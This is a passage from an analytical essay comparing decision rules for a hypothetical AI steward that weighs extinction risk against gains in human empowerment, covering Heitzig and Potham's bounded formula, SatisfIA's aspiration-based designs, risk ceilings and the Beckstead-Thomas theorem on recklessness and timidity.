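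How much of this loss appears in the total depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose people stay at 20 bits forever when they could soon have reached 40 (about a trillion outcomes each). A steward that adds up reachable outcomes counts stagnation as a loss of 99.9999 per cent of the future, almost as bad as extinction. One that adds up bits counts it as a loss of half. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with all three parameters at 1, stagnation is only about a millionth as bad as extinction. Whichever rule it used, a steward that measured losses from today's level, instead of from what people could have had, would count no loss.

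A plain sum of bits thus counts stagnation as a very serious loss, but a smaller one than extinction, which seems reasonable. The bounded formula's result is hard to accept if the missing options include cures for most diseases, or the freedom to live in ways nobody can yet imagine.

If most of today's hazard comes from research now under way, halting growth would lower that hazard, and stagnation would also be less dangerous than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model implies. A critic made this point in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 draft. Some hazard would remain, because existing nuclear weapons and knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens would not go away.

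### Projects that reduce danger and projects that add options

Background risk is a reason to accept projects that make later years safer, but it does not by itself justify projects that only enlarge people's options. If the research programme's gain is permanent and the programme leaves background risk unchanged, the expected length of the future still cancels out, so the break-even risk stays at 1 in 21 under a plain sum and about 1 in 2.1 million under Heitzig and Potham's formula. Higher background risk does lower the expected loss from risking the future to bring forward a gain that would have come anyway, but only because the expected future is shorter.

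A project that reduces later risk makes the expected future longer, so the future's length no longer cancels out of the calculation. With all three parameters at 1 and future years discounted by 1 per cent, a steward following Heitzig and Potham's formula would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 4.5 per cent to halve a background risk of 0.1 per cent. The same steward would refuse a one-in-a-million risk in return for unlimited options. The formula therefore doesn't block every large project, and it is extremely restrictive mainly for those that don't change later risk.

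The case for safety projects can also lead a steward to accept a series of gambles that each look worthwhile but together make extinction almost certain. Halving a constant background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year doubles humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. A steward that added up bits without discounting later years would accept almost a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve this. After ten such projects, humanity would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of still existing, although its expected future would be no shorter than before.

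Many real projects both raise and lower risk. Research that doubled everyone's options might give people new vaccines and the wealth to pay for safety, but it might also enable more of them to make a pathogen. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, almost any growth makes people safer in the end, provided that they spend enough of it on protection. A steward would need evidence that this spending was likely. It would also have to expect developers to exaggerate, because even under a risk cap they could gain by claiming that their project will make the world safer.

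## The view that no total should be maximized

The formulas discussed so far differ in how much extinction risk a gain can justify, but under each, the steward picks whatever scores highest. Some researchers object to this because any measure of human power leaves something out, and a steward that maximizes the score may sacrifice whatever is missing. Heitzig and Potham think their own measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power. Heitzig also leads SatisfIA, a research project based on the hypothesis that nobody should let a highly capable AI system maximize any measure of the state of the world.

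Instead of maximizing the total, a steward could keep it from falling below its present level, prefer better actions only loosely, or aim for a set level and stop there. It could also ignore the total and limit extinction risk directly. These proposals mostly respond to the danger of a faulty measure. Freezing happens even when the measure is right, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

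### The total as a limit

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a permissibility constraint. The AI system would spend its effort helping its principal, the person or organization it works for, but it could take only actions that are not expected to reduce humanity's power in the long run. With ρ set to 1, an action is permissible if

E[2^(−L)] ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γᵣ).

The left side is the expected long-term disempowerment after the action. The right side is what long-term disempowerment would be if today's total, P, stayed the same forever.

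For a one-off project that would permanently raise everyone's power but might cause extinction, the constraint sets the same condition as maximizing the total, because both compare the project with an unchanging status quo. The risk cap is therefore also the same, at about one in a million for people at 20 bits. If the constraint used a plain sum of bits, it would allow a risk of up to 1 in 21 for doubling everyone's options, as maximizing that sum would.

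The two approaches give different answers when the status quo is changing. Suppose people are about to rise from 20 bits to 30 whatever the steward does. The constraint still uses 20 as the baseline, so it would let the principal add an extinction risk of almost one in a million for no benefit to anyone else. A maximizer would refuse because the risk lowers the total.

Background risk causes the opposite problem, because it can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. The right side of the constraint is calculated as if today's power lasted forever, and no real option would achieve that. With γᵣ at 0.99 a year and the other parameters at 1, a population at 20 bits would fail the test if its background risk stayed above about one in 100 million a year, even if everyone gained unlimited power tomorrow. The risk from natural disasters alone could exceed that limit. The steward would then have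 no permissible action, not even refusing the project. Heitzig and Potham warn that a related constraint, under which the long-term total must never fall, might also be impossible to satisfy.

A designer could fix this by comparing each project with what would happen if the steward refused it. Refusal would then always be permissible, and so would a project that reduced background risk enough. But the risk cap for projects that only add options would not change.

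Another possibility is to measure from the total on the day the steward starts work. If people began at 20 bits and have since reached 30, the cap stays near one in a million instead of tightening to one in a billion. This eases the freezing that comes with growing power, but it also lets the steward risk everything people have gained since the start. If each new offer comes as a surprise and people survive the first risk, the steward may take the same risk again on the next offer.

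### Making better actions more likely

Heitzig and Potham's main proposal is soft maximization, in which the AI system chooses at random but gives better actions a higher probability. If Q is the long-term total that an action leads to, in bits, then

probability of the action ∝ 2^(βQ).

The parameter β sets how strongly the system maximizes. At β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely to be chosen, and at β = 5 it is 32 times as likely. As β grows without limit, the system approaches strict maximization.

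Suppose everyone has 10 bits, and a project would raise them permanently to 20 with a 1 per cent risk of extinction. With the other parameters at 1, the status quo has a disempowerment score of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The project's expected score is 0.99 × 2⁻²⁰ + 0.01, or about 0.0100. This is 10.2 times as high, so the status quo is better by log₂ 10.2, or about 3.4 bits.

At strength 1, the odds against the steward accepting the project are about 10 to 1, so it accepts 9 per cent of the time. If it received the same offer every year, it would more likely than not accept within eight years. At strength 5, the odds against accepting are about 110,000 to 1. At either strength, the steward sometimes takes, by chance, a risk it has calculated to be bad.

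Softness does allow some projects that a strict maximizer would block. Suppose the research programme, which doubles everyone's options from 20 bits, carries an extinction risk of one in a million, about twice its break-even risk. A steward at strength 1 would allow it 39 per cent of the time. But the same steward would still refuse it 38 per cent of the time if the risk were only one in 10 million, at which the formula clearly favours the programme. Softness makes the decision partly random without changing the threshold, and chance is a poor way to decide whether humanity should take a risk.

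The odds also depend on how many options there are. If the steward at 10 bits could choose among a hundred versions of the risky project, each with its own share of the probability, it would pick one of them 91 per cent of the time at strength 1. If the status quo is a constant 20 bits, a far worse action, one certain to cause extinction, scores 20 bits lower, so the odds against the steward choosing it at strength 1 are about a million to one. A steward that made a thousand decisions a day, each with such an action available, would take one after about three years on average.

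Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the world model may contain errors and the measure has gaps. Those are good reasons to distrust small differences in the score, but they don't justify giving a catastrophic action a chance of being chosen. SatisfIA suggests using a safety measure to remove dangerous candidates before drawing at random from the rest. For a steward, this filter would determine how much extinction risk to accept, and the finite β would affect only the choice among the remaining actions.

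### Aiming for a level

SatisfIA's own designs give an AI system an aspiration, a goal it can meet completely, instead of a quantity to maximize. In the simplest version, the system must make the expected total equal a chosen number. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that any plan could produce. The project calls the range between them the feasibility interval. If the system's model of the world is correct, some plan can meet the target if and only if the target lies within this interval.

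The easiest way to prove that a system can hit any number in the interval on average is to have it choose at random, with the right probability, between the plan that maximizes the total and the plan that minimizes it. This is alarming because a system asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, which would produce the right temperature on average but the wrong one in either case.

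The project's actual algorithm is more moderate. At each step it picks two candidate actions, one expected to land at or below the target and one at or above it, and mixes them so that the expected result equals the target. It then adjusts the remaining target and repeats. Because many plans can meet the same target, designers can choose among them for safety.

If people have 20 bits and the target is 25, a steward of this kind would accept a safe project that took everyone to 25, and would then have no reason to gamble on reaching 40. A steward that maximized a plain sum of bits would accept an extinction risk of up to 37.5 per cent to move everyone from 25 to 40.

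But an expected total of 25 bits could also come from an even chance of 50 bits or extinction. The safety criterion has to exclude that gamble. One simple criterion, keeping the total from varying much between possible outcomes, would favour the safe project.

The design is less reassuring when no safe project reaches the target. Suppose the only way to raise the total is a project that leads to 40 bits if it succeeds but carries a 25 per cent risk of extinction, for an expected total of 30. A steward aiming for exactly 25 would accept it half the time, exposing humanity to a 12.5 per cent risk of extinction overall. No plan can meet a target of 35, because it lies outside the feasibility interval. The designer must then lower the target or let the steward get as close as it can, which means maximizing the expected total.

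An exact target can require harm. If people have 26 bits and the target is 25, a 3.8 per cent chance of extinction would lower the expected total to the target. SatisfIA also allows a target range, such as 25 bits or more, which removes the need to lower the total. When the range extends to the highest attainable total, the design becomes a form of satisficing, which means accepting anything that is good enough.

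Once people have reached the target range, further gains don't count. If the safety criterion is the probability of extinction, the steward will refuse every project that makes extinction more likely, as it would under strict priority for survival. With a target of 20 bits or more, it would never allow the research programme, whose only benefit is to take people from 20 bits to 21. Somebody could raise the target periodically, but whenever no safe project met the new level, the steward would have to take a risk to reach it. The risk to humanity would then depend on who sets the target and how much they know about the available projects.

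Safety criteria that look only one step ahead can also lead to strange behavior. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. A criterion meant to discourage extreme actions makes it do nothing for four days, so it has to harvest six on each of the last two. A similar criterion makes it harvest six on each of the first two days. A steward with a deadline for reaching 25 bits might likewise put off modest projects until only a drastic one could succeed in time. The project addresses this by using criteria that take later steps into account, and by applying them loosely instead of minimizing any one of them.

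### Ceilings on extinction risk

A simpler rule would forbid any project that adds more than a fixed extinction risk, say 0.1 per cent. Like Heitzig and Potham's risk cap, this ceiling limits the reward for exaggerating a project's benefits, but it doesn't tighten as people become more powerful, as theirs does. The research programme could go ahead at a risk of one in a million whether people had 20 bits or 200.

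By itself, the ceiling allows any risk below it, whatever the benefit. It would allow a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, which amounts to eight million expected deaths, in exchange for a slightly better video game, so it needs a second test of whether the benefit justifies the risk. Under a plain sum, a project with that risk would have to give people who have 20 bits of empowerment about 0.02 bits more each, or 1.4 per cent more options.

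Even if every project passes both tests, the risks build up. If 1,000 projects each carry the maximum risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The rule also depends on what counts as one project, since a developer could divide a plan with a 0.5 per cent risk into five stages of 0.1 per cent each. A yearly ceiling would prevent this within any one year, but 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent a year would leave the same 37 per cent chance of survival.

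A lifetime budget caps the total risk from all the projects a steward ever permits, say at 1 per cent, so the combined risk stays small however many projects people propose. But ten projects at 0.1 per cent each would use up that budget. The steward would then have to refuse everything that carries any risk, including a cure for all disease with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. To avoid wasting the budget on early projects, the steward would have to guess what later generations might want to do. It might also save the budget for something better and never use it.

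The two limits treat past risks differently. Once humanity has survived a dangerous project, that danger is over, and the eleventh project is no more likely to cause extinction than the tenth was. A steward that looks only forward therefore has no reason to allow the tenth and refuse the eleventh. A lifetime budget makes it refuse anyway, so two civilizations with the same people, technology and prospects would get different answers if one had taken more risks in the past. A defender can reply that the steward commits to a budget for the whole series before it starts, when every risk still lies ahead. That is a reasonable argument for making the commitment, but it is harder to explain to the people who later go without the cure.

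Either limit must also specify whether it counts the risk a project adds or its net effect on survival. The system for stopping new diseases in the earlier example carries a one-off risk of 0.5 per cent but improves humanity's chance of surviving the century. A ceiling of 0.1 per cent on added risk would block it, while a ceiling on net risk would allow it. Counting the net effect is better for survival if the forecasts are sound, but it lets a developer offset a risk taken now with promised future safety that nobody can check before the steward has to decide.

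### Absolute prohibitions and uncertainty

Ceilings are one way to apply an absolute moral prohibition, such as "never cause human extinction", when an action's outcome is uncertain. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Smith and Jackson argue that such prohibitions fit badly with uncertainty. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) sets out the three rules that Smith and Jackson consider. The first forbids any action with some chance of breaking the prohibition, which would rule out nearly everything people do. The second forbids only actions that are certain to break it, which would rule out almost nothing. The third sets a ceiling by forbidding actions whose chance of breaking it exceeds some threshold.

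Their main objection to thresholds is a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting them. The marksman's moral theory requires shooting a deliberate killer but absolutely forbids shooting someone who doesn't know what they are doing. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of innocence is above a threshold of 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. Judged separately, each shooting is permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

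Judging each shot separately does not help. If the marksman had one bullet and could hit both skiers with it, that single shot would exceed the threshold, yet it seems absurd that the number of bullets should matter. Similarly, a steward with a risk ceiling of 0.1 per cent would allow two research programmes that each carry a 0.06 per cent risk if they were proposed separately, but refuse them as a package.

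Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent chance of a wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both. This reply is little help with extinction risks, because the same people bear the risk of every project. According to the encyclopedia, Huemer raised this difficulty for repeated risks to one person, as did Smith and Jackson. Huemer also objected that the reply favours exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just over it. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, it would favour separate risks of 0.09 per cent for each of eight billion people, which would kill about seven million of them, over a risk of 0.11 per cent for one.

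Critics also complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney treats keeping an absolute duty as better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. In the simplest case, the safe option dominates if the risky one has at least a 50 per cent chance of breaking the duty. This threshold is principled, but a steward using it as its only test could accept a 49 per cent risk of extinction. Tarsney calls his answer to the problem of accumulated risks "intuitively imperfect".

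Lee-Stronach replies that Smith and Jackson's objection defeats only prohibitions that ignore the alternatives. He proves that theories with such prohibitions do go wrong under risk, but argues that few people, if any, hold one. A prohibition that depends on the other available options can avoid the problem. For a steward, a fixed ceiling on total extinction risk might forbid every option, including refusal, because background risk may put them all above it. A rule that compares the options can still recommend the least dangerous one.

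The encyclopedia describes another way to represent an absolute prohibition, proposed by Lazar and Lee-Stronach and, separately, by Black. It caps the total value of ordinary benefits and gives breaking the prohibition a negative value larger than that cap. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then saving lives can never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so.

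This makes the prohibition workable by turning it into a bounded rule with a risk cap, so the steward is again maximizing a total. It leaves open how to treat repeated choices, and Lee-Stronach says the approach needs a principled account of whether to judge single actions or whole sequences. If each project can earn up to 100 afresh, the steward can take one 10 per cent risk after another. If the limit covers all projects together, the first great success uses up most of it, and the steward will then refuse almost any risk.

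## Whether any rule avoids both freezing and gambling

A steward that adds up bits will accept almost any risk of extinction if the gain is large enough. One that follows Heitzig and Potham's formula, with people at 20 bits and all three parameters at 1, will refuse a one-in-a-million risk whatever the gain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how good uncertain prospects are must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, so a formula in between could avoid both recklessness and timidity only by being non-transitive.

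They begin with a story in which a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

### The three properties and the proof

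A payoff here is an amount of something good, such as years of life or bits of empowerment, above a baseline of getting nothing. A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, it implies that a chance of that size at some larger finite payoff is better than getting the first payoff for certain.

A theory is timid if a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any finite increase in the payoff. More exactly, however strictly we define "slight", there are a payoff x and probabilities p and q, with q positive and slightly below p, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q. A theory is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

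To prove the result, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. We can start with any sure payoff and lower its probability in slight steps to any target, say one in a trillion, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the last. If the theory is transitive, it ranks the final prospect, a one-in-a-trillion chance of something enormous, above the sure payoff. Because this works for any starting payoff and any target probability, the theory is reckless.

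Beckstead and Thomas require any standard for a slight change in probability to count a small interval around each probability as close to it. This rules out steps that keep shrinking and never pass some probability above the target. Once the steps come near such a supposed barrier, one more step reaches it and the next goes below it.

A steward that maximizes an expected score, with extinction scored at 0, is reckless if the score has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Ordinary risk aversion, modeled by a logarithmic score, does not prevent recklessness, because a logarithm flattens as it rises but still has no limit. Giving small chances of success less weight than their probability does not prevent it either. If one chance in a thousand is weighted as one in a million, a payoff that scores more than a million times as high as the safe option still justifies the gamble.

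### Ten thousand projects

For a civilization, the baseline is extinction and the payoff is what the survivors can do. Suppose people start with 30 bits of empowerment each, and a steward receives 10,000 offers in turn. Each offer would permanently give everyone 10 more bits, or about a thousand times as many options, at a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction. Refusing carries no risk. If the steward accepts every offer, humanity's chance of surviving is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

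A steward that adds up reachable outcomes accepts every project, since each one multiplies the expected number of outcomes by about 1,023. A steward that adds up bits accepts a project as long as 0.999 × (E + 10) is greater than E, where E is the number of bits each person has. It stops when people reach 9,990 bits, after 996 projects, when the chance of survival is 37 per cent. It stops only because 10 more bits are by then too small a gain to outweigh the risk. If each project doubled everyone's bits instead, it would accept all 10,000 projects.

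Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with all three parameters at 1, the risk cap falls below 0.1 per cent once people have about 10 bits. At 30 bits, the steward would refuse the first project even if the gain were unlimited.

A civilization learns the result of each project before starting the next, so each time it survives, it faces the same 0.1 per cent risk on the next one. The person trading with the devil learns the result only after making all the trades.

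The table compares six rules, assuming everyone starts with 30 bits. Its second column gives the break-even risk for a project that permanently doubles everyone's options.

| Rule | Break-even risk for a doubling | Response to the 10,000 offers | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reachable outcomes | 50% | Accepts all; 1 in 22,000 chance of survival | Gambles readily, even for modest gains |
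| Sum of bits | 3.2% | Accepts 996; 37% chance of survival | A large enough gain justifies almost any risk |
| Logarithm of total outcomes | 0 | Refuses all | Scores extinction at minus infinity |
| Bounded total (Heitzig and Potham, parameters at 1) | 1 in 2.1 billion | Refuses all | Freezes at today's level of power |
| Worst-off person only | 3.2% | Accepts 996; 37% chance of survival | Ignores what happens to everyone else |
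| Survival first | 0 | Refuses all | Options only break ties |

The worst-off rule gives the same result as the sum of bits only because everyone in the example is equal. If one person had only one binary choice, doubling everybody's options would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent, because that person's score would rise from 1 bit to 2.

### Rules that fall to minus infinity

The third rule in the table adds up everyone's outcomes and then takes the logarithm, so it gives no finite score to a world where the total is zero. Gamblers know a version of it as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet and can repeat it many times. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after twenty bets is about 1 in 27,000. Kelly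 advised maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means staking 20 per cent of current wealth each time. A gambler who follows this advice never stakes everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A gambler following the Kelly rule can choose a small stake, but a project that might end humanity puts everyone at stake, so the rule forbids it however small the risk. The usual argument for the rule is that, over a long series of bets, a Kelly gambler almost certainly ends up ahead of one who always stakes some other fraction. That is a good reason to avoid an endless series of 0.1 per cent risks, which would make extinction certain. It does not justify forbidding every risk, though. If the first risk were 0.1 per cent and each later one were half the one before, the whole endless series would carry less than a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction, yet the rule would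 still forbid every risk in it.

The rule also gives little weight to disasters that leave survivors. Killing half of humanity halves the total number of outcomes, which lowers the total by 1 unit on the logarithmic scale, the same amount that doubling everyone's options adds. A steward following the rule would therefore accept almost a 50 per cent risk of killing four billion people for the chance to double everyone's options.

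In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. When people have little evidence about how bad a catastrophe could be, the probability of an outcome may fall only slowly as the outcome gets worse. If an extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything to secure that unit.

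In a simplified example, well-being is −1/c, where c is future consumption as a share of today's. There is a one-half chance that c is 1/2, a one-quarter chance that it is 1/4, a one-eighth chance that it is 1/8, and so on. The first possibility adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected loss, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and each later one also adds 1, so the total is infinite.

William Nordhaus and other critics replied that the theorem depends on how the formula behaves very close to zero, and that the loss from even the worst catastrophe needs a finite limit. If consumption in the example cannot fall below about a millionth of today's level, the expected loss is 21. If the floor is about a trillionth, the expected loss is 41. A floor therefore makes the expected loss finite, but its size depends on where the floor is set.

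Heitzig and Potham's 2026 formula has such a floor, since no one can score below 0 bits, but their 2025 version had none. Under the 2025 version, with all three parameters at 1, a one-in-a-million chance of everyone falling to −20 bits would have been about as bad as certain extinction at 0 bits. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a similar curve, −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives, and notes that extending it to negative numbers leads to extreme sacrifices to avoid tiny risks of something very bad.

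Limiting the loss from extinction does not settle how a rule should treat gains. If extinction counted as leaving one reachable outcome, a rule based on the logarithm of the total would allow an extinction risk of up to 1.6 per cent for a doubling at 30 bits. The rule would also be reckless. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough gain could justify almost any risk of extinction.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

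Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The devil's customer would then refuse to trade once the chance of getting anything fell below some threshold. The simplest version of this rule fails because we can split any outcome into many less likely ones. Ten years of happy life could go in trillions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore them all and treat the ten years as worthless.

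Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version. It ranks a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the extremes at each end up to a threshold probability, and averages the rest. The extremes are used only to break ties. This avoids recklessness but is oddly timid, since a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

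It would also do little to stop a civilization from gambling. Suppose a steward adds up reachable outcomes but ignores extremes with a probability below 1 in 10,000. It would refuse all 10,000 projects as a package, because it would ignore the 1 in 22,000 chance of success. But it would accept a package of 9,000, which humanity has a 1 in 8,100 chance of surviving. If the projects were offered one at a time, it would accept all 10,000, because each has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Raising the threshold to 1 per cent would make things worse, because the steward would then ignore the 0.1 per cent risk of extinction in each project and accept the project for any benefit, however small.

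The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that formal decision theories are models that stop working outside their proper range, and that people can reasonably disregard them when probabilities fall below a threshold he prefers to leave vague. Richard Chappell objected in the comments that anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, with or without a formula. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not commit in advance to a response in such a remote case.

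That is a reasonable position for a person who will never face the devil's offers. A steward's designer has less freedom, because the steward will do something in response to each offer. The steward could pass the hard cases to a human committee, but then Chappell's objection would apply to the committee.

### Giving up transitivity

Some philosophers respond to such puzzles by denying that "better than" is transitive. On this view, each of the 10,000 projects can be an improvement even though accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. Beckstead and Thomas do not examine this option in depth, but they think their results make it reasonable to take it more seriously.

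This creates the same difficulty for a steward as a fixed risk ceiling does. The steward would refuse the whole series as a package but accept it one project at a time. A steward that looked ahead could avoid this by deciding to stop after, say, the tenth project. But it would then have to refuse the eleventh even though it judged accepting to be better, so it would freeze anyway.

### Accepting recklessness

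Recklessness may be better than timidity if timidity is bad enough. In a summary of the paper, Tomi Francis points out that timidity is harder to accept when choosing for other people. Someone might reasonably decide that a hundred more years of life is enough for them, but it is harder to deny that saving ten times as many lives is worth a slightly lower chance of success.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes decisions depend on distant events that we can't affect. Compare a chance p + q of n lives with a chance p of n + N lives. A timid theory implies that the second is sometimes no better, even if N is a trillion times n and q is a trillionth of p. Now suppose that n of these lives are in another galaxy and will exist with probability p whatever we do. We are then choosing between a chance q of adding n lives and a much larger chance p of adding N. The second is obviously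 better, yet a timid theory can imply that it isn't, because of what may happen in the other galaxy.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, with a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley. In the general version Russell sets out, if recklessness is false, some risky project is no better than a safe one when nothing else is uncertain. Adding the same uncertainty about the distant past to both can make the risky project better by stochastic dominance, the test that Tarsney applied to absolute duties. But if historians discovered exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the risky project would again be no better, whatever they found. Someone who rejects recklessness must therefore prefer the risky project now while knowing that any discovery would remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

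Russell replies that recklessness has the same fault. A reckless theory must allow for a gamble like the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on without limit. A steward that adds up lives must rank this gamble above any prize it offers, because its expected value is infinite. Suppose there are two such gambles, and the second is better because it offers slightly more at every stage. Once the second has been played, its result is a finite prize, which is worse than the first gamble, still unplayed. So the second gamble is better than the first, yet none of its possible results is. Wilkinson's argument assumes that this can never happen, so its premises contradict its conclusion.

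Russell finds a similar conflict in the argument about distant galaxies. The argument assumes that unaffected regions never change which option is better, but he shows that this cannot always hold if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be the St Petersburg game, with possible results of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Games X and Y depend on W's result and an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X produces 1 life and Y produces one less than twice W's result. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each therefore produces 1, 3, 7 and so on, with the same probabilities as W's 2, 4, 8, so W is better than either. If unaffected regions never matter, having W both here and in another galaxy must be better than having X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce twice W's result, so both arrangements produce the same number of lives.

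Versions of both principles that cover only a finite number of possible outcomes avoid these contradictions, and with some further assumptions they still support some form of recklessness. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept the limited versions once the general ones have failed. He does not claim to have shown that recklessness is false, but his results mean that a designer can choose a bounded rule without going against a decisive argument.

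A reckless steward would also act in ways that are hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly sure that no one can ever achieve anything of infinite value. It could use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Under weak further assumptions, reckless decision-makers prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, so they would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and might never stop.

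### A bound far above today's level

By the theorem, a bounded rule must refuse some slight increase in risk however large the gain, but people need not meet such a refusal soon. A designer could choose a score that keeps rising long enough for the steward to approve most of the projects people propose over the coming centuries.

The cost of doing so is easy to calculate. Let S be today's score, with extinction at 0, and let M be the upper limit. A steward that maximizes the expected score accepts a project only if the chance of survival is at least S divided by the new score. Over a series of projects these fractions multiply and the scores in between cancel, as they do when a steward adds up bits. Humanity's chance of surviving the whole series, however long, is at least S/M, so the total risk is at most

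1 − S/M.

This is also the risk cap for a single project with unlimited gains. The designer can therefore choose the most risk humanity should ever take to gain more options, then work out the curve from that limit. If each person now has 30 bits and the limit is 10 per cent, one suitable score is 1 − 10^(−I/30), where I is the number of bits per person.

The table gives the results for three such limits and for Heitzig and Potham's formula with all three parameters set to 1. The last column assumes that people's options grow by 2 per cent a year.

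| Limit on total risk, starting from 30 bits | Break-even risk for a doubling | Level at which the steward refuses a 0.1% risk for any gain | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81% | 90 bits | 2,100 years |
| 1% | 0.14% | 45 bits | 525 years |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 30 bits | None |
| About 1 in a billion (Heitzig and Potham) | 1 in 2.1 billion | 10 bits | Already past |

With the 10 per cent limit, the steward would accept the first six of the 10,000 projects and refuse the seventh. Humanity would have a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving all six, and each person would then have about 10¹⁸ times as many options as before. Refusing a 0.1 per cent risk at that point is much easier to defend than refusing it today. The steward would refuse smaller gains earlier, and after about 900 years it would no longer accept a 0.1 per cent risk for a single doubling.

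Unlike a lifetime budget for extinction risk, this rule doesn't require the steward to remember past risks, because past projects affect the decision only through what people can do now. But the limit on total risk holds only if people keep what they gain. If they lost it and developers offered it again, the steward could take the same risk a second time.

A limit on bits is also not enough if something else in the total can grow without limit. Without discounting, a steward using this score would still gamble repeatedly to make humanity last longer, as would one that adds up bits. Discounting future years by 1 per cent a year limits the value of a longer future too. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the future is worth about 91 full years, and eliminating that risk would raise this to 100. The steward would therefore accept at most a 9 per cent total risk from projects that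 only make humanity safer.

The higher bound also weakens some objections to timidity. Beckstead and Thomas object that bounded rules are extremely averse to risk even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a coin toss will leave everyone with 40 bits if it lands heads and 1 bit if it lands tails. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, losing about three trillionths of a bit on tails would outweigh gaining unlimited power on heads. With the 10 per cent limit, the loss would have to be about 0.6 bits, a large part of the 1 bit people would have.

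They also point out that bounded rules can favour long shots. Suppose a steward could either double everyone's options, from 30 bits to 31, or prepare to give one binary choice each to 10 million hidden people who have no choices and who exist with a probability of one in a million. With all three parameters at 1, helping the hidden people would be the better option. If the steward instead added up each person's score using the curve with the 10 per cent limit, the doubling would count about 80 million times as much as helping the hidden people.

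Loosening the bound in Heitzig and Potham's formula means reducing the product ρξη from 1 to about 0.11. Doing this by reducing ξ, which controls aversion to inequality, weakens the protection of people with little power. Unlimited power for one person who started with 1 bit could then make up for twelve others losing their last binary choice.

Reducing ρ, the aversion to uncertainty, keeps that protection but brings back the dependence on distant places. With all three parameters at 1, the steward adds up each person's expected disempowerment, so people whom a project does not affect drop out of the comparison, but they remain in it when ρ is 0.11. If another galaxy held vastly more powerless people than live on Earth, the risk cap here would then fall from about 10 per cent to about one in a billion, even if nothing on Earth had changed.

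Uncertainty about which rule is right could also undo any bound. Beckstead and Thomas show that a steward that averages the scores of several rules, weighted by plausibility, becomes reckless if even one of them is unbounded. Suppose the steward gives 99 per cent of the weight to the score with the 10 per cent limit and 1 per cent to the sum of reachable outcomes, scaling both so that today counts as 1 and extinction as 0. The steward would then accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to give everyone a hundred times as many options. Using the bounded score alone, it would accept only about a 4 per cent risk. A designer who wants the limit to hold would have to keep unbounded rules out of the average, or have the steward follow only the rule that seems most plausible.

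## Who is counted, and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it contains

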